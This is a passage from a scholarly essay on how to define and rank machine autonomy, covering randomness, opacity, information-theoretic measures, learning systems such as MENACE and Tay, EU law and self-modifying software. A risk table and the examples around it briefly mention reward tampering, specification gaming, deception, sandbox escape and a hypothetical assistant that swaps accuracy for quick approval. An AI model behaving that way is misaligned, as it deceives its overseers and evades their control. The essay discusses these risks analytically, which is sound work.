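Even before the fix, the server was deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests from all its users would produce the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server still looks nondeterministic to an individual user, because other people's requests are not part of that user's input. Both descriptions are correct because they differ only in what they count as the input.

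Whether deliberate randomness makes a program's output indeterminate also depends on how the program is described. Most programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. A toy version might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, it always produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. Practical generators use far longer calculations, but most are just as repeatable.

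The description of a program as output = f(input, state; parameters) therefore leaves something out when the program uses such numbers. A fuller version is:

output = f(input, state, seed; parameters)

A language model at a temperature of 1 has indeterminate output if an assessor counts only the prompt as input. If the random seed also counts, and the software adds numbers in a fixed order, the same input always gives the same output. The model then drops from level 3 to level 2 only because the assessor counted another input. Some machines take random numbers from physical noise and so have no seed. As with the lottery program, a record of the numbers lets someone replay a run afterwards but not predict it.

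A system's opacity depends on who is trying to understand it. Simmler and Frischknecht judge opacity by whether "the user and/or observer" can trace how the system gets from input to output, but these may be two people with very different knowledge. A bank clerk may not know how the loan program weighs an applicant's debts, while the programmer who chose the weights can explain every decision. Even the simple calculator, Simmler and Frischknecht's example for level 1, is opaque to most of its users, since few people could describe the steps by which it finds a square root.

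More knowledge doesn't always remove opacity. An engineer with full access to a neural network with billions of parameters can follow every multiplication that led to an answer and still not understand why the network gave it. This makes the question about non-transparency ambiguous, because "trace" could mean following the steps or understanding the reasons. For the loan program the two are almost the same, because each weight has a meaning.

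An assessor could reduce these problems by specifying the inputs and the observer before answering the questions. The observer might be a loan officer who has read the manual and sees the application but not the random seed. Two assessors who disagreed could then find out why. The level would still depend partly on what a particular person knows about the machine, while most people expect a scale of machine autonomy to describe the machine alone.

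### Randomness without self-direction

A more basic objection is that acting randomly is different from directing oneself. Suppose an engineer changes a delivery robot so that it turns left or right at random at every junction. Nobody can predict where it will go, so its output is indeterminate. But the change makes the robot worse at delivering parcels without giving it any more control over its route.

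Biehl and Polani define an action roughly as something an entity does that no observer within the same system could have predicted. A truly random event would then count as an action, which they admit is counterintuitive. They hope to exclude such events through the choice of what counts as an entity, or by requiring actions to serve a goal, but they have not yet formally defined what serving a goal means.

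They also mention the complication that random numbers can be useful. A burglar can easily avoid a security robot that patrols a warehouse on a fixed schedule, so a robot that varies its rounds at random does a better job. But the robot is effective because of the policy of varying its rounds, and no single random draw matters much. If the engineer wrote that policy, the draws give the robot no more control over its task than a fixed schedule would.

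Antsaklis (2019), in *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*, defines autonomy in a way that avoids rewarding randomness. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all the goals despite all the uncertainties, without outside intervention. The uncertainty is mostly about what the system has to cope with, such as bad weather or worn parts, and not about what it will do. Antsaklis summarizes this as:

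L = M_G × M_U

where L is the level of autonomy, M_G measures the goals that the system can achieve and M_U measures the uncertainties under which it can achieve them.

A car's cruise control shows how much autonomy in this sense differs from unpredictability. Its goal is to hold a steady speed despite uncertainties such as hills, wind and engine temperature. A cruise control that can handle steeper hills has more autonomy, but it makes the car's speed more predictable. Only the engine's response varies, depending on the road. This resembles the Ministry of Defence's combination of predictable overall activity and unpredictable individual actions. The robot that turns at random would score badly because it achieves little.

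The formula is less exact than it looks. Antsaklis acknowledges that autonomy is difficult to measure, especially when two systems have different goals. When he applies the formula to the six levels of driving automation, he scores every level 10 for goals and raises the uncertainty score from 0.1 at level 0 to 10 at level 5. The products run from 1 to 100, but they only reproduce the order the levels already had.

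### A measure that subtracts the noise

In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed a measure of autonomy that doesn't need a list of goals. It uses information theory, which treats uncertainty as a quantity. They described the measure as tentative and noted that quantitative measures of autonomy were surprisingly rare.

The basic quantity is entropy. If a system can be in several states with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, its entropy is:

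H = −Σ_i p_i log2(p_i)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes the measure as a difference between two conditional entropies:

A_m = H(V_t | E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}) − H(V_t | V_{t−1}, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m})

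V_t is the state of the system at time t, E is the state of its environment, and m is the number of past steps of the environment that the observer knows. (The original version counts these steps from 0, so its A_0 is the same as A_1 here.)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about what the system will do next after watching only the environment. If it is zero, the environment completely determines what the system does. The second term is the uncertainty left when the observer also learns the system's previous state. Neither the known environment nor that state explains this remaining uncertainty, so the measure subtracts it as noise. The difference measures how much the system's own past helps determine what it does next.

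Pure randomness does not raise the score. For a fair coin tossed at every step, knowing the environment leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss, and knowing the last toss as well still leaves 1 bit, so A = 1 − 1 = 0.

Another example is a bit of memory that starts as 0 or 1 at random and flips at every step. Someone who sees only the environment cannot tell which value it currently holds, so the first term is 1. Anyone who knows its last value knows the next one, so the second term is 0 and A = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The table gives the same calculation for three more systems, assuming that someone presses or holds the button at random half the time and that the push-button lamp also starts at random.

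| System | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given its own last state too | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tossed at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp that is on only while someone holds a button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bit that flips at every step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit that flips nine times out of ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Lamp that switches on or off when someone presses a button | 1 | 0 | 1 |

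The last lamp shows a difficulty with the measure. Its next state depends on both its current state and whether someone presses the button, and knowing only one of these doesn't help predict it. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) discusses the same pattern as a logical function called XOR. It compares A with a simpler quantity, A*, which ignores the environment and measures only how much a system's present state reveals about its next one. The push-button lamp scores 1 bit on A but zero on A*, because knowing that the lamp is on now doesn't reveal whether it will be on next.

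Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system cannot influence its environment, and A* when it fully controls its environment. Most interesting machines fall between these extremes. For example, a driverless car and the drivers around it react to each other, so the recorded movements alone may not show which of them caused what. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version for such cases, but it requires knowing how the parts influence one another. It also does not settle cases like the push-button lamp, where system and environment produce the result jointly.

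The flipping bit's score also depends on what the observer knows. If the observer knew that the bit started at 0 and had counted the steps, the first term and the score would both be zero. Albantakis notes that the second term is always zero for deterministic systems. Their score is then the uncertainty of an observer who can see the surroundings but not the machine, which is very close to the opacity that Simmler and Frischknecht started from.

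The measure excludes noise only if the noise doesn't persist in the system's state. A coin tossed at every step scores zero, but a coin tossed once and then left on a table scores 1 bit, because its present state fully determines its next one. Something similar happens in a language model if the conversation's text counts as part of its state. Each randomly chosen token stays in the text and influences later tokens, so the model's apparent self-direction depends partly on random choices.

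A clock can score even higher. Suppose a wall clock has 720 positions, one for each minute in 12 hours, and someone starts it at a random position. The current position determines the next one, so the clock scores log2(720), or about 9.5 bits, far more than anything in the table. Adding a second clock that starts independently doubles the score to 19 bits. Krakauer and colleagues show that, in general, enlarging a system can raise its score on either measure but never lower it. A large enough collection of clocks could therefore outscore many useful robots, although each clock follows a fixed rule that nothing it encounters can change.

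## Adaptivity and openness to new data

A machine that learns, unlike a clock, changes its later behavior in response to what it encounters. Simmler and Frischknecht rank such machines near the top of their scale of autonomy, and identify them by asking whether the system can learn from its experience. This question is harder to answer than it seems because software can change its responses in at least three ways, only one of which alters its parameters.

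### Three ways to adapt

Suppose a museum uses an assistant built on a language model to draft letters. On Monday an employee tells it to write dates with the day first.

An AI assistant can learn a good deal from the text of a conversation, although its parameters stay fixed. If an employee pastes in three old letters, for example, the assistant's next draft may copy their tone. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts for the rest of the conversation but doesn't carry over to a new one.

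Suppose the museum switches on a memory feature. The software around the model saves a short note about the dates and puts it at the start of every later conversation. On Tuesday the assistant gets the dates right without a reminder. The model's parameters haven't changed, and deleting the note brings back the old behavior.

In a third arrangement, the supplier trains the model every night on the corrections the museum's staff made that day. After a few weeks, the assistant puts the day first in dates without a note or instruction. The training has spread this habit over very many parameters, and it may have had side effects, such as a stiffer tone in letters that nobody corrected. Deleting conversations and notes doesn't undo any of this, so the supplier has to restore an older copy of the parameters or retrain the model.

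| What changes | How to undo it | Does the system learn from its experience? |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the current conversation | Start a new conversation | Probably not |
| Saved notes | Delete the notes | Yes, judging by its behavior |
| The parameters | Restore an earlier copy | Yes |

The answers in the last column depend on what Simmler and Frischknecht mean by learning. They say an adaptable machine expands the knowledge its programmers gave it and changes how it responds, and that its output can be "permanently adapted". Nightly training clearly qualifies. Following an instruction within one conversation probably doesn't, because the change doesn't last. If temporary changes counted, a web form that greets users by the name they have just typed would also be learning.

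An assistant's saved notes are hard to classify. They expand what the assistant knows and can last for years, but they don't involve a learning algorithm, which is Simmler and Frischknecht's example for this level. However, Simmler and Frischknecht wrote their taxonomy for people who can't inspect parameters, and to such people an assistant with notes can look the same as a retrained one. Counting the notes as learning therefore seems more faithful to the taxonomy's purpose.

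Oddly, a fixed model with web access has no level on the scale because it isn't adaptive, but adding a file of notes makes it adaptive and puts it directly at level 5.

### Changing state and changing the rules

Simmler and Frischknecht drew partly on the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, who wanted to know when a piece of software counts as an agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, describe an agent as a system that moves between states according to transition rules. It has three properties:

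- **Interactivity:** It can respond to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** It can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** It can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

The museum's assistant is interactive because each message changes its state. It is autonomous in this sense if a built-in timer makes it start a summary of the week's letters every Friday. Nightly training makes it adaptable, since the same message in the same conversation can lead to a different reply afterwards. Autonomy in this sense requires much less than technical autonomy does in most taxonomies, and even a kitchen timer counting down to zero has it.

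In the research report *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), Floridi and Sanders add that all three properties make sense only at a stated level of abstraction, which they define as a chosen set of observables. Each observable is a variable that stands for some feature of the system and has a declared range of values. For a driver, a traffic light has one observable with the values red, amber and green, while an engineer building the light needs the wavelength as a number.

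A system can gain or lose a property when the observables change. To someone who watches a rock for ten seconds from ten meters away, the rock doesn't interact with anything. Over a longer period, it interacts with its surroundings by absorbing heat during the day, releasing it at night and slowly eroding.

Some of their examples are less convincing. They say a swinging pendulum becomes adaptive once the description includes air resistance, but air slows the pendulum by the same law throughout, so it is hard to see which rule has changed. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), a chapter on their work, also criticizes their examples and the three criteria.

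Floridi and Sanders's example of software that learns matters most for ranking levels of autonomy. The software appears adaptive at a level of abstraction that includes only its interactions with its surroundings. They say that once someone reveals the program code, the software turns out to be simply following rules and so is not adaptive. Most customers have the first view because the seller keeps the code secret.

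### A matchbox machine that learns

*Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later chapter by Floridi, explains this with MENACE, a matchbox machine that Donald Michie, an early machine learning researcher, described in 1961. MENACE plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the colored beads in each box stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If MENACE loses, the operator removes the beads it played. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two, and after a win, with four.

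Suppose one box holds four red beads and four blue ones, so MENACE plays red half the time. If it plays red and loses, one red bead comes out, and the chance of red falls to three in seven, or 43%. If it next plays blue from that box and wins, three blue beads go in, and the chance of red falls to 30%. After enough games, MENACE no longer loses.

A spectator at a single game can't tell whether MENACE learns. Over a long tournament, the spectator can see its play improve and may conclude that its rule for choosing moves is changing. But the operator, who sees the boxes and the instructions, knows that the rule stays the same and only the number of beads changes. Every move is a random draw from the box for the current position, and every result adds or removes beads in the same way.

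The same is true of any program that learns by a fixed procedure. Write s for the program's state, x for its input and θ for its parameters, with a prime for the next value of each:

s' = g(s, x; θ)

θ' = U(θ, x)

Here g is the rule for changing the state, and U is the update rule, such as a training procedure. If an observer sees only s and x, the rule that leads from s to s' seems to change whenever θ does. But the observer can also treat the parameters as part of the state, and write z for the pair (s, θ). Then:

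z' = F(z, x), where F((s, θ), x) = (g(s, x; θ), U(θ, x))

The transition rule F never changes, so by Floridi and Sanders's definition, a learner described in this much detail does not adapt. In MENACE, s is the position on the board and θ is the contents of the boxes. (MENACE's update also depends on which boxes the game used, but adding this to U doesn't affect the argument.)

Random numbers can be treated as additional inputs. If a program can rewrite its update rule, the state must also include that rule, but the argument still holds as long as something fixed governs the rewriting.

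Conversely, almost any machine seems to adapt if the description leaves out enough. A calculator gives the sine of 90 as 1 when set to degrees and about 0.89 when set to radians. Someone who doesn't know about the setting would think the calculator had changed its rule, yet Simmler and Frischknecht use a simple calculator as their example of a level 1 system.

### Whether learning makes a system indeterminate

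A system that can learn is still determined, by Simmler and Frischknecht's own definition, if neither g nor U involves chance. Each condition of the system, including its parameters, then leads to exactly one next condition. Their claim that a learning system "can no longer be completely determined or tracked" is therefore wrong about the machine, though it may be right for a person who sees only the machine's inputs and outputs.

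Floridi and Sanders use a chess example to show how missing information can look like chance. To a spectator who can see which column each piece is in but not which row, captures seem to be a matter of luck and the game looks almost random. A second spectator who sees only the rows has the same trouble, but the two can reconstruct the game if they combine what they know. Similarly, a learner's behaviour can look random to an observer who cannot see its parameters.

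MENACE, a matchbox machine from the 1960s, counts against the rest of the claim, that nobody can track a system that learns. It is both adaptive and transparent, since anyone can open its boxes and count the beads. The ladder has no level for this combination, which is one of the six missing profiles that Simmler and Frischknecht's argument seemed to rule out.

Learning does make prediction harder in another way, because it makes earlier tests less useful. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, point out that developers normally finish testing a program and then release it with its code fixed. If an error appears, some group of people understands the code well enough to explain it. Software that learns in use keeps changing after the tests, and probably nobody on the development team understands the changed version equally well. (Miller and colleagues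 say that its code changes, though in a neural network this usually means the parameters.)

The main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 to pick up people's habits of speech. The company had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. After some users made a coordinated effort to provoke it, Tay posted racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours. With a full record of the messages Tay received, engineers might have been able to replay how it went wrong. But even with perfect knowledge of F, they couldn't have known the day before what people were going to send.

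### Who is responsible for what a machine learns

If a machine's behavior depends on inputs that nobody could foresee, its makers may seem less responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argues that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will do, and therefore isn't morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

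Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, reach the opposite conclusion using Floridi and Sanders's own method. They ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They imagine that the agent is controlled by a table, which might have entries such as "in this state, with this input, do this". The table can be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. They also distinguish two levels of abstraction, the user's view of the agent and the designer's.

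From the designer's view, an unmodifiable table is enough to distinguish an artificial agent from a human one. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that an agent with such a table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. An agent with a fully modifiable table is a harder case, because it could learn and might meet all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that even then the designer retains strong moral responsibility.

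One possible reason is that the update rule is fixed. The people who set up the museum assistant's nightly training chose how corrections change its parameters, whose corrections count and whether anyone checks the result in the morning, even though they did not choose the present parameters themselves.

Floridi and Sanders's best reply is that looking at a system's code isn't privileged over other ways of viewing it. Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, doubts that tracing an agent's behavior to its designer would show that the agent isn't a moral agent. If it did, neuroscience might one day show that people aren't moral agents either. The same reply works for adaptivity. A child's brain may also follow fixed rules at the level of cells, but people don't conclude from this that children don't learn.

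Floridi adds that the right level of abstraction depends on its purpose. A child can treat a shoe as a ship, but that doesn't help anyone reach America. A user who wants to know whether the assistant still behaves as it did last month can sensibly call it adaptive. Likewise, an engineer who wants to replay its training can describe it by one fixed rule.

This answer seems right, but it creates a difficulty for the ladder. If a machine is adaptive only under some descriptions, an assessor has to choose a description before deciding whether the machine is adaptive, and Simmler and Frischknecht don't say which one to choose. Floridi's appeal to purpose helps only when the assessors share a purpose. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* denies that any level of abstraction is natural, so assessors can't settle the choice by examining the machine.

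On responsibility, Floridi largely agrees with Grodzinsky and colleagues. He says designers stay responsible for what they build, and he has only ever called artificial agents accountable, not responsible. He compares designers to parents, who may be responsible for how their adult son behaves but don't go to prison for his crimes. The comparison is weaker for software, because designers can inspect a program's parameters or restore an earlier copy, while parents have no such control over their son.

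Matthias also infers too quickly that developers are blameless when they can't predict a program's behavior. Miller and colleagues say that ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse for the people who release it. Developers can expect to be surprised and take precautions, even if they don't know what the surprise will be. For example, Microsoft could have had people monitor Tay's messages closely enough to keep the offensive ones from the public.

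Miller and colleagues contrast Tay with Candid, a social media platform whose software learned to score people's posts and held back the most negative ones. Like Tay, the software learned from what the public wrote, but it published nothing of its own, so a mistake harmed one user at a time. Tay was therefore far more dangerous to release, even though the two programs could have the same level of autonomy on Simmler and Frischknecht's scale.

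### Openness and the edge of the system

Tay's users supplied much of the material it learned from, and Microsoft couldn't specify in advance what they would write. Openness, the last property on the ladder, covers such unforeseen input as well as cooperation with other systems. Simmler and Frischknecht add that cooperation can produce abilities that none of the systems has alone. These abilities come from how the systems coordinate, so no programmer defined them in advance.

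The museum's assistant could be open to new data in several ways. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. With tools, the model writes a request, such as a query to the ticketing system, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The assistant might also exchange messages with another agent, such as one a shipping company uses to arrange deliveries of paintings.

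In all these cases the model usually just receives more text, so whether the system is open depends on which parts we count as belonging to it. Suppose the assistant has fixed parameters, saved notes and web search, and random draws make its output vary. The table counts the saved notes as learning.

| What belongs to the system | Adaptive | Open | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | No | No | 3 |
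| The model and its notes | Yes | No | 4 |
| The model, its notes and the search software | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The assistant is the same in every row. In the first row, something else supplies the notes and web pages as inputs, much as a person might paste them in. In the last row, the system fetches the pages itself. Extending the boundary can also make a system less open. For example, messages from the shipping company's agent come from outside the museum's assistant, but they are internal to a system that includes both agents.

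A buyer would normally assess the whole product, which here means the last row. The supplier's engineers may have tested only the model, so they could correctly report level 3 while the museum correctly reports level 5. Adaptivity ratings also depend on what counts as the system when people take part in the updates. If engineers review each night's training and install the new parameters by hand, the model doesn't change itself, but the service that includes the engineers still learns from its customers.

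Openness also depends on how an assessor describes the input. When the bank's loan program at level 3 uses the day's interest rate, its programmer at least knows that the input will be a number and where it will come from. In an open system, nobody has specified the sources. But an engineer could describe everything the museum's model might ever read as "text up to a certain length". Under that description, which specifies the input completely, even a model that searches the whole web is closed.

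The effects of openness depend on how the system adapts, which a simple "yes" to the question about openness doesn't show. Suppose the assistant finds a web page that gives the wrong painter for one of the museum's pictures. If it keeps nothing, one letter contains a mistake. If it saves the error in its notes, later letters repeat it until someone deletes the note. If the letters then become training data, the error can enter the parameters, where it is much harder to find, and may reach other museums that use the same model. Simmler and Frischknecht's example for level 5 is of this last kind.

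### Adaptiveness in legal definitions

Lawmakers have given adaptivity a smaller role. In November 2023, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system, which many governments have copied. The new version describes AI systems as differing in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", so a system may have little or no adaptiveness and still be AI. The OECD's explanatory memorandum gives two examples of adaptiveness, speech recognition that adapts to a person's voice and a music service that adapts to a listener's taste. Either could adapt by changing its parameters or by saving a profile that a fixed model uses.

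The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses similar wording, describing an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its introductory text explains adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that allow a system to change while in use, and autonomy as some independence from human involvement. The Act treats these as separate properties, whereas Simmler and Frischknecht make learning a part of autonomy.

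The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition stress the word "may". A system doesn't need to learn after deployment to count as AI, so a company can't avoid the Act by freezing its model's parameters. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, don't change the definition.

Adaptivity matters more in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. If such a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its provider must guard against feedback loops, in which biased output becomes input for later learning. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act, but changes made by learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

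A provider could precisely document an update rule without knowing what parameters it will produce. But the exemption covers changes to the system "and its performance", so describing the training procedure would probably not be enough. If the museum's supplier sold a version that sorted job applications and retrained itself every night, the supplier would also have to state in advance how that training could change the system's performance.

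## Systems that change their own parameters, code or goals

The museum's supplier can describe nightly retraining in advance because the training procedure stays the same while the parameters change. A system that could rewrite its training procedure would be much harder to document. Both revised versions of Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder put roughly this kind of system at the top, but describe it differently.

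### Two descriptions of the top level

Gaggioli and colleagues' level 5 covers systems that continuously update their models, interact with complex environments and may revise their own goals or parameters. They associate the highest levels with "symbiosis", in which a person and an AI system work so closely that they form a single creative unit. A symbiotic system has to reconfigure its own parameters "recursively" as its interaction with the user develops.

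Gaggioli and colleagues illustrate symbiosis with an imaginary composer, Sofia, who wears a brain-computer interface. The system turns her neural activity into music, offers her new musical ideas and adjusts to how her brain responds. They acknowledge that symbiosis is still largely theoretical. They also cite a real device, a dress that converts the wearer's brain activity into movement and light, but don't describe it as changing its own parameters.

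Gaggioli and colleagues do not define "recursively". Nightly retraining also changes a system's parameters in response to its users, and each night's training can start from the previous night's result. If that counts as recursive, the museum's assistant already qualifies. The property doesn't clearly separate level 5 from level 4 either, since symbiotic systems can be at both. Gaggioli and colleagues also want these systems to make their workings visible to the user, but a system must be opaque to reach the top of the original ladder.

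Gipiškis and colleagues call their top level "autopoietic". The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term in the 1970s for living cells, which continually produce their own parts.

An AI system qualifies for the top level if it can either modify or replicate itself, but these two abilities have little in common. A computer worm can copy itself across a network without learning or changing, while a system that redesigns itself may exist in only one copy. It is also unclear whether changing parameters counts as self-modification. If it does, any system that learns by changing its parameters qualifies, and the top level adds little to the level for adaptable systems.

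Gipiškis and colleagues link particular risks to the levels:

| Level | Risks they give as examples |
|---|---|
| 2, non-transparent | Misuse by people |
| 4, adaptable | Reward tampering (interfering with the signal that measures success) and specification gaming (meeting the letter of an objective but not its intent) |
| 5, cooperative | Deception, and persuasion that leads to unauthorized actions |
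| 6, autopoietic | Escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and self-replication |

This works as a checklist but is less reliable as a guide to which systems are dangerous. Self-replication belongs at level 6 by definition, but the other risks can appear at lower levels. A chatbot with fixed parameters could talk an employee into revealing a password, and a model that learned to game its objective during development may keep doing so after its developers fix its parameters. Anyone who relied on the levels could therefore underestimate the danger of a system with fixed parameters.

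Gipiškis and colleagues are cautious about all the higher levels of autonomy. They believe adequate safeguards for autonomous general-purpose AI don't yet exist, and recommend that suppliers advise customers against building highly autonomous systems with their models, or even forbid it.

### From outputs to objectives

"Self-modification" can refer to changes of very different kinds. The museum's assistant could in principle make all of these:

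| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | The assistant words a letter differently |
| Memory | It saves a note about date formats |
| Parameters | It trains on the day's corrections |
| Update rule | It decides to learn only from senior staff's corrections |
| Code | It writes itself a new program for searching old letters |
| Objective | It stops aiming for accurate letters and aims for quick approval |

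Changes lower in the table tend to have wider effects. A new output affects one letter, new parameters affect every letter the model writes, and a new update rule affects all the parameters that later training produces. A new objective changes what counts as an improvement in everything else.

The order is approximate, because an update rule is usually part of the code and a new search program may not affect training. The order also does not show how much a change matters, since correcting a typing error in the code is trivial but one night of bad training can ruin the assistant.

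### Who may revise a decision

In July 2026, the computer scientist Cheng Tan proposed a stricter order in *Defining AI-Native Systems*. Companies use "AI-native" to advertise databases, clouds and developer tools, and Tan wanted to give the label a precise meaning. In Tan's hierarchy of decisions, each level determines the options available at the next. Many of Tan's examples involve a cache, which is a small, fast store of data that must discard something when full.

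| Level | What people or programs decide there | Example for a cache |
|---|---|---|
| L0, purpose | What the system is for and what counts as correct | 99.9% of requests should take under 2 milliseconds |
| L1, design | The main parts and how they connect | The discard routine should receive a new kind of information |
| L2, implementation | The program that does each job | Replace the discard routine with a different algorithm |
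| L3, policy | Settings and parameters | Discard the least often used item, not the least recently used |
| L4, runtime | A single action | Discard this item now |

L0 is the highest level, the reverse of most scales. Adapting at a level means revising a decision made there because of information that arrived after the original choice, while all higher levels stay fixed. L4 allows no adaptation because a runtime decision is over as soon as the system makes it. According to Tan, almost every system built before AI coding agents had an adaptive range of L3 at most, so without human intervention it could change only its settings and parameters.

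Tan then distinguishes carrying out a decision from having the authority to change how it is made. A neural network may choose every item that a cache discards, but if engineers installed it and only they can retrain it, Tan concludes that it has no revision authority and therefore no autonomy. If such a network were opaque and its output random, it would reach level 3 on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder but get no grade in Tan's scheme.

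The grades depend on the highest level that an AI process can revise by itself. A self-tuning system (S3) changes its settings, a self-rewriting system (S2) changes its programs, and a self-architecting system (S1) changes its design. Tan considers S1 an aspiration for now.

Each grade also has a weak form, in which a person or a schedule starts the revision. If an engineer asks an AI agent to rewrite the discard routine, the result is only weak S2. For full S2, the system must detect by itself that changing the settings no longer helps and that it needs a new program. Tan calls the part that does this an escalation detector, and thinks it may be harder to build than the part that writes the program.

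Two kinds of decision don't fit in this hierarchy, so Tan gives each its own axis. The allocation axis covers who or what makes each decision. For example, "the agent tunes and people approve" could apply to settings or to programs. The verification axis covers whether a proposed change goes into use, what tests it has to pass and how to reverse it. Of two systems that rewrite their own programs, one might install each new version immediately while the other first tests it on recorded traffic and keeps the old version ready. They would have the same adaptive range, but the first is plainly more dangerous.

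The boundary between settings and programs is also a matter of convention, as Tan acknowledges. A threshold is at L3 if it is in a settings file and at L2 if it is written into the program, so an engineer could change the level at which a system adapts by moving one number to another file. Tan sees this as a useful freedom for designers, who can put the decisions that change most often where they are easiest to revise. But it is a weakness in a ladder that ranks systems by whether they change their parameters or their code.

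The top boundary is not entirely clear either, because Tan lists a system's performance target under design in one place and under purpose in another. This matters because, by definition, people set the purpose of an AI-native system.

Tan argues that autonomy belongs to the process that maintains a system, not to the product. A self-driving car on the road follows a fixed policy. The process that maintains it collects driving data, produces new software, tests it in simulation and sends it to the whole fleet. Tan grades this process S2. That grade seems too high if engineers do much of the work, because adaptive range counts only changes made without human intervention.

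### Self-adaptive software

Engineers were designing programs that adjust themselves long before AI could write code. In 2001 Paul Horn of IBM proposed "autonomic computing", in which computer systems would manage themselves as the nervous system regulates breathing, without conscious effort. Researchers later summarized the proposal as four main abilities: self-configuration, self-healing, self-optimization and self-protection.

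*Self-X Characterization of Autonomous Systems* (Miadowicz, Maldonado Quinto and Felderer, 2024), a survey from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), found 184 different "self-x" properties in 150 papers, meaning abilities whose names begin with "self". Only 34 appeared in at least three papers, and merging those with similar meanings left 21.

The names can make simple abilities sound impressive. Self-replication, for example, may just mean copying part of a system to handle more work. An online shop that automatically starts extra copies of its server software on a busy evening replicates itself without human help, so it has the property that defines Gipiškis and colleagues' top level, even if it has none of the other properties.

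The survey also separates parametric adaptation, such as changing the speed of an assembly line, from structural adaptation, such as replacing a faulty component. This is close to the difference between changing parameters and changing code. Miadowicz and colleagues conclude that an autonomous system may be adaptive but needn't be, since simpler methods can be enough in a stable environment. They also report that researchers disagree about whether an autonomous system has to learn.

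Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, gives self-adaptation a more definite place. Autonomy has five aspects:

- **Perception:** interpreting what the sensors detect.
- **Reflection:** building and updating a model of the surroundings.
- **Goal management:** choosing which goals to pursue in the present situation.
- **Planning:** working out how to achieve them.
- **Self-adaptation:** adjusting behavior through learning and reasoning, and changing how the system manages goals and plans.

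Sifakis calls a thermostat automated but not autonomous because it has none of these five aspects. Its readings need no interpretation, its goals are fixed, and a simple rule switches the heating on and off. An autonomous system needs at least one of the five, so a chess robot that chooses between strategies could qualify without being able to change itself. Self-adaptation is one aspect among several, not the highest level of autonomy. Sifakis also denies that self-organization is essential to autonomy, because an ordinary network of simple controllers is self-organizing if it can switch between ways of coordinating, and thinks similar arguments apply to other properties with "self" in their names.

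In this design, the self-adaptation module can add or remove a goal after an exceptional event or at another agent's request. A self-driving car with a punctured tire might drop the goal of arriving on time and add the goal of stopping somewhere safe. Its designers would probably approve of this change because it serves the purpose they gave the car.

A car that decided to stop carrying passengers would be changing its purpose, unlike the car with the puncture. A definition of autonomy that mentions changing goals, as the ISO's does, needs to distinguish these cases, or it will rank the car with the puncture at the highest level of autonomy.

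### What "recursive" adds

A change is recursive if it affects how the system makes later changes. Most systems that adjust themselves meet this condition only weakly, if at all.

A system can change its own parameters while the rule for changing them stays fixed. Suppose a heating controller estimates that an hour of heating warms a room by 2 degrees, but measures a rise of only 1.5. It moves its estimate halfway toward the measurement, to 1.75, and does the same after every later measurement. A recommender that retrains every night on the day's clicks may have millions of parameters instead of one, but its training procedure is also fixed.

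If the controller noticed that its estimates were jumping about and started moving only a quarter of the way, it would be changing how it learns. In the earlier notation, an ordinary learner changes its parameters θ by a fixed update rule U, while this controller changes U as well:

θ' = U(θ, x)

U' = V(U, x)

Now V is the fixed rule. A designer could add another rule to change V, then another to change that one, and so on without end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a way around this regress, which is to put the improvement procedure inside the program that it edits. If P_n is the current version of the program and r_n is the record of past test results, then:

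P_(n+1) = P_n(P_n, r_n)

Each version reads its own code and the results, then writes the next version. It can also change the procedure for writing new versions.

Some things outside the program still stay fixed, such as the computer that runs it and the tests that produce r_n. As with MENACE, the matchbox machine, an observer who describes enough of the system can find one unchanging rule. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if an agent's outside resources stay fixed, a single fixed program could simulate the agent together with all its edits. Editing may make the agent much faster or better at using its experience, but it doesn't by itself let the agent solve new kinds of problems.

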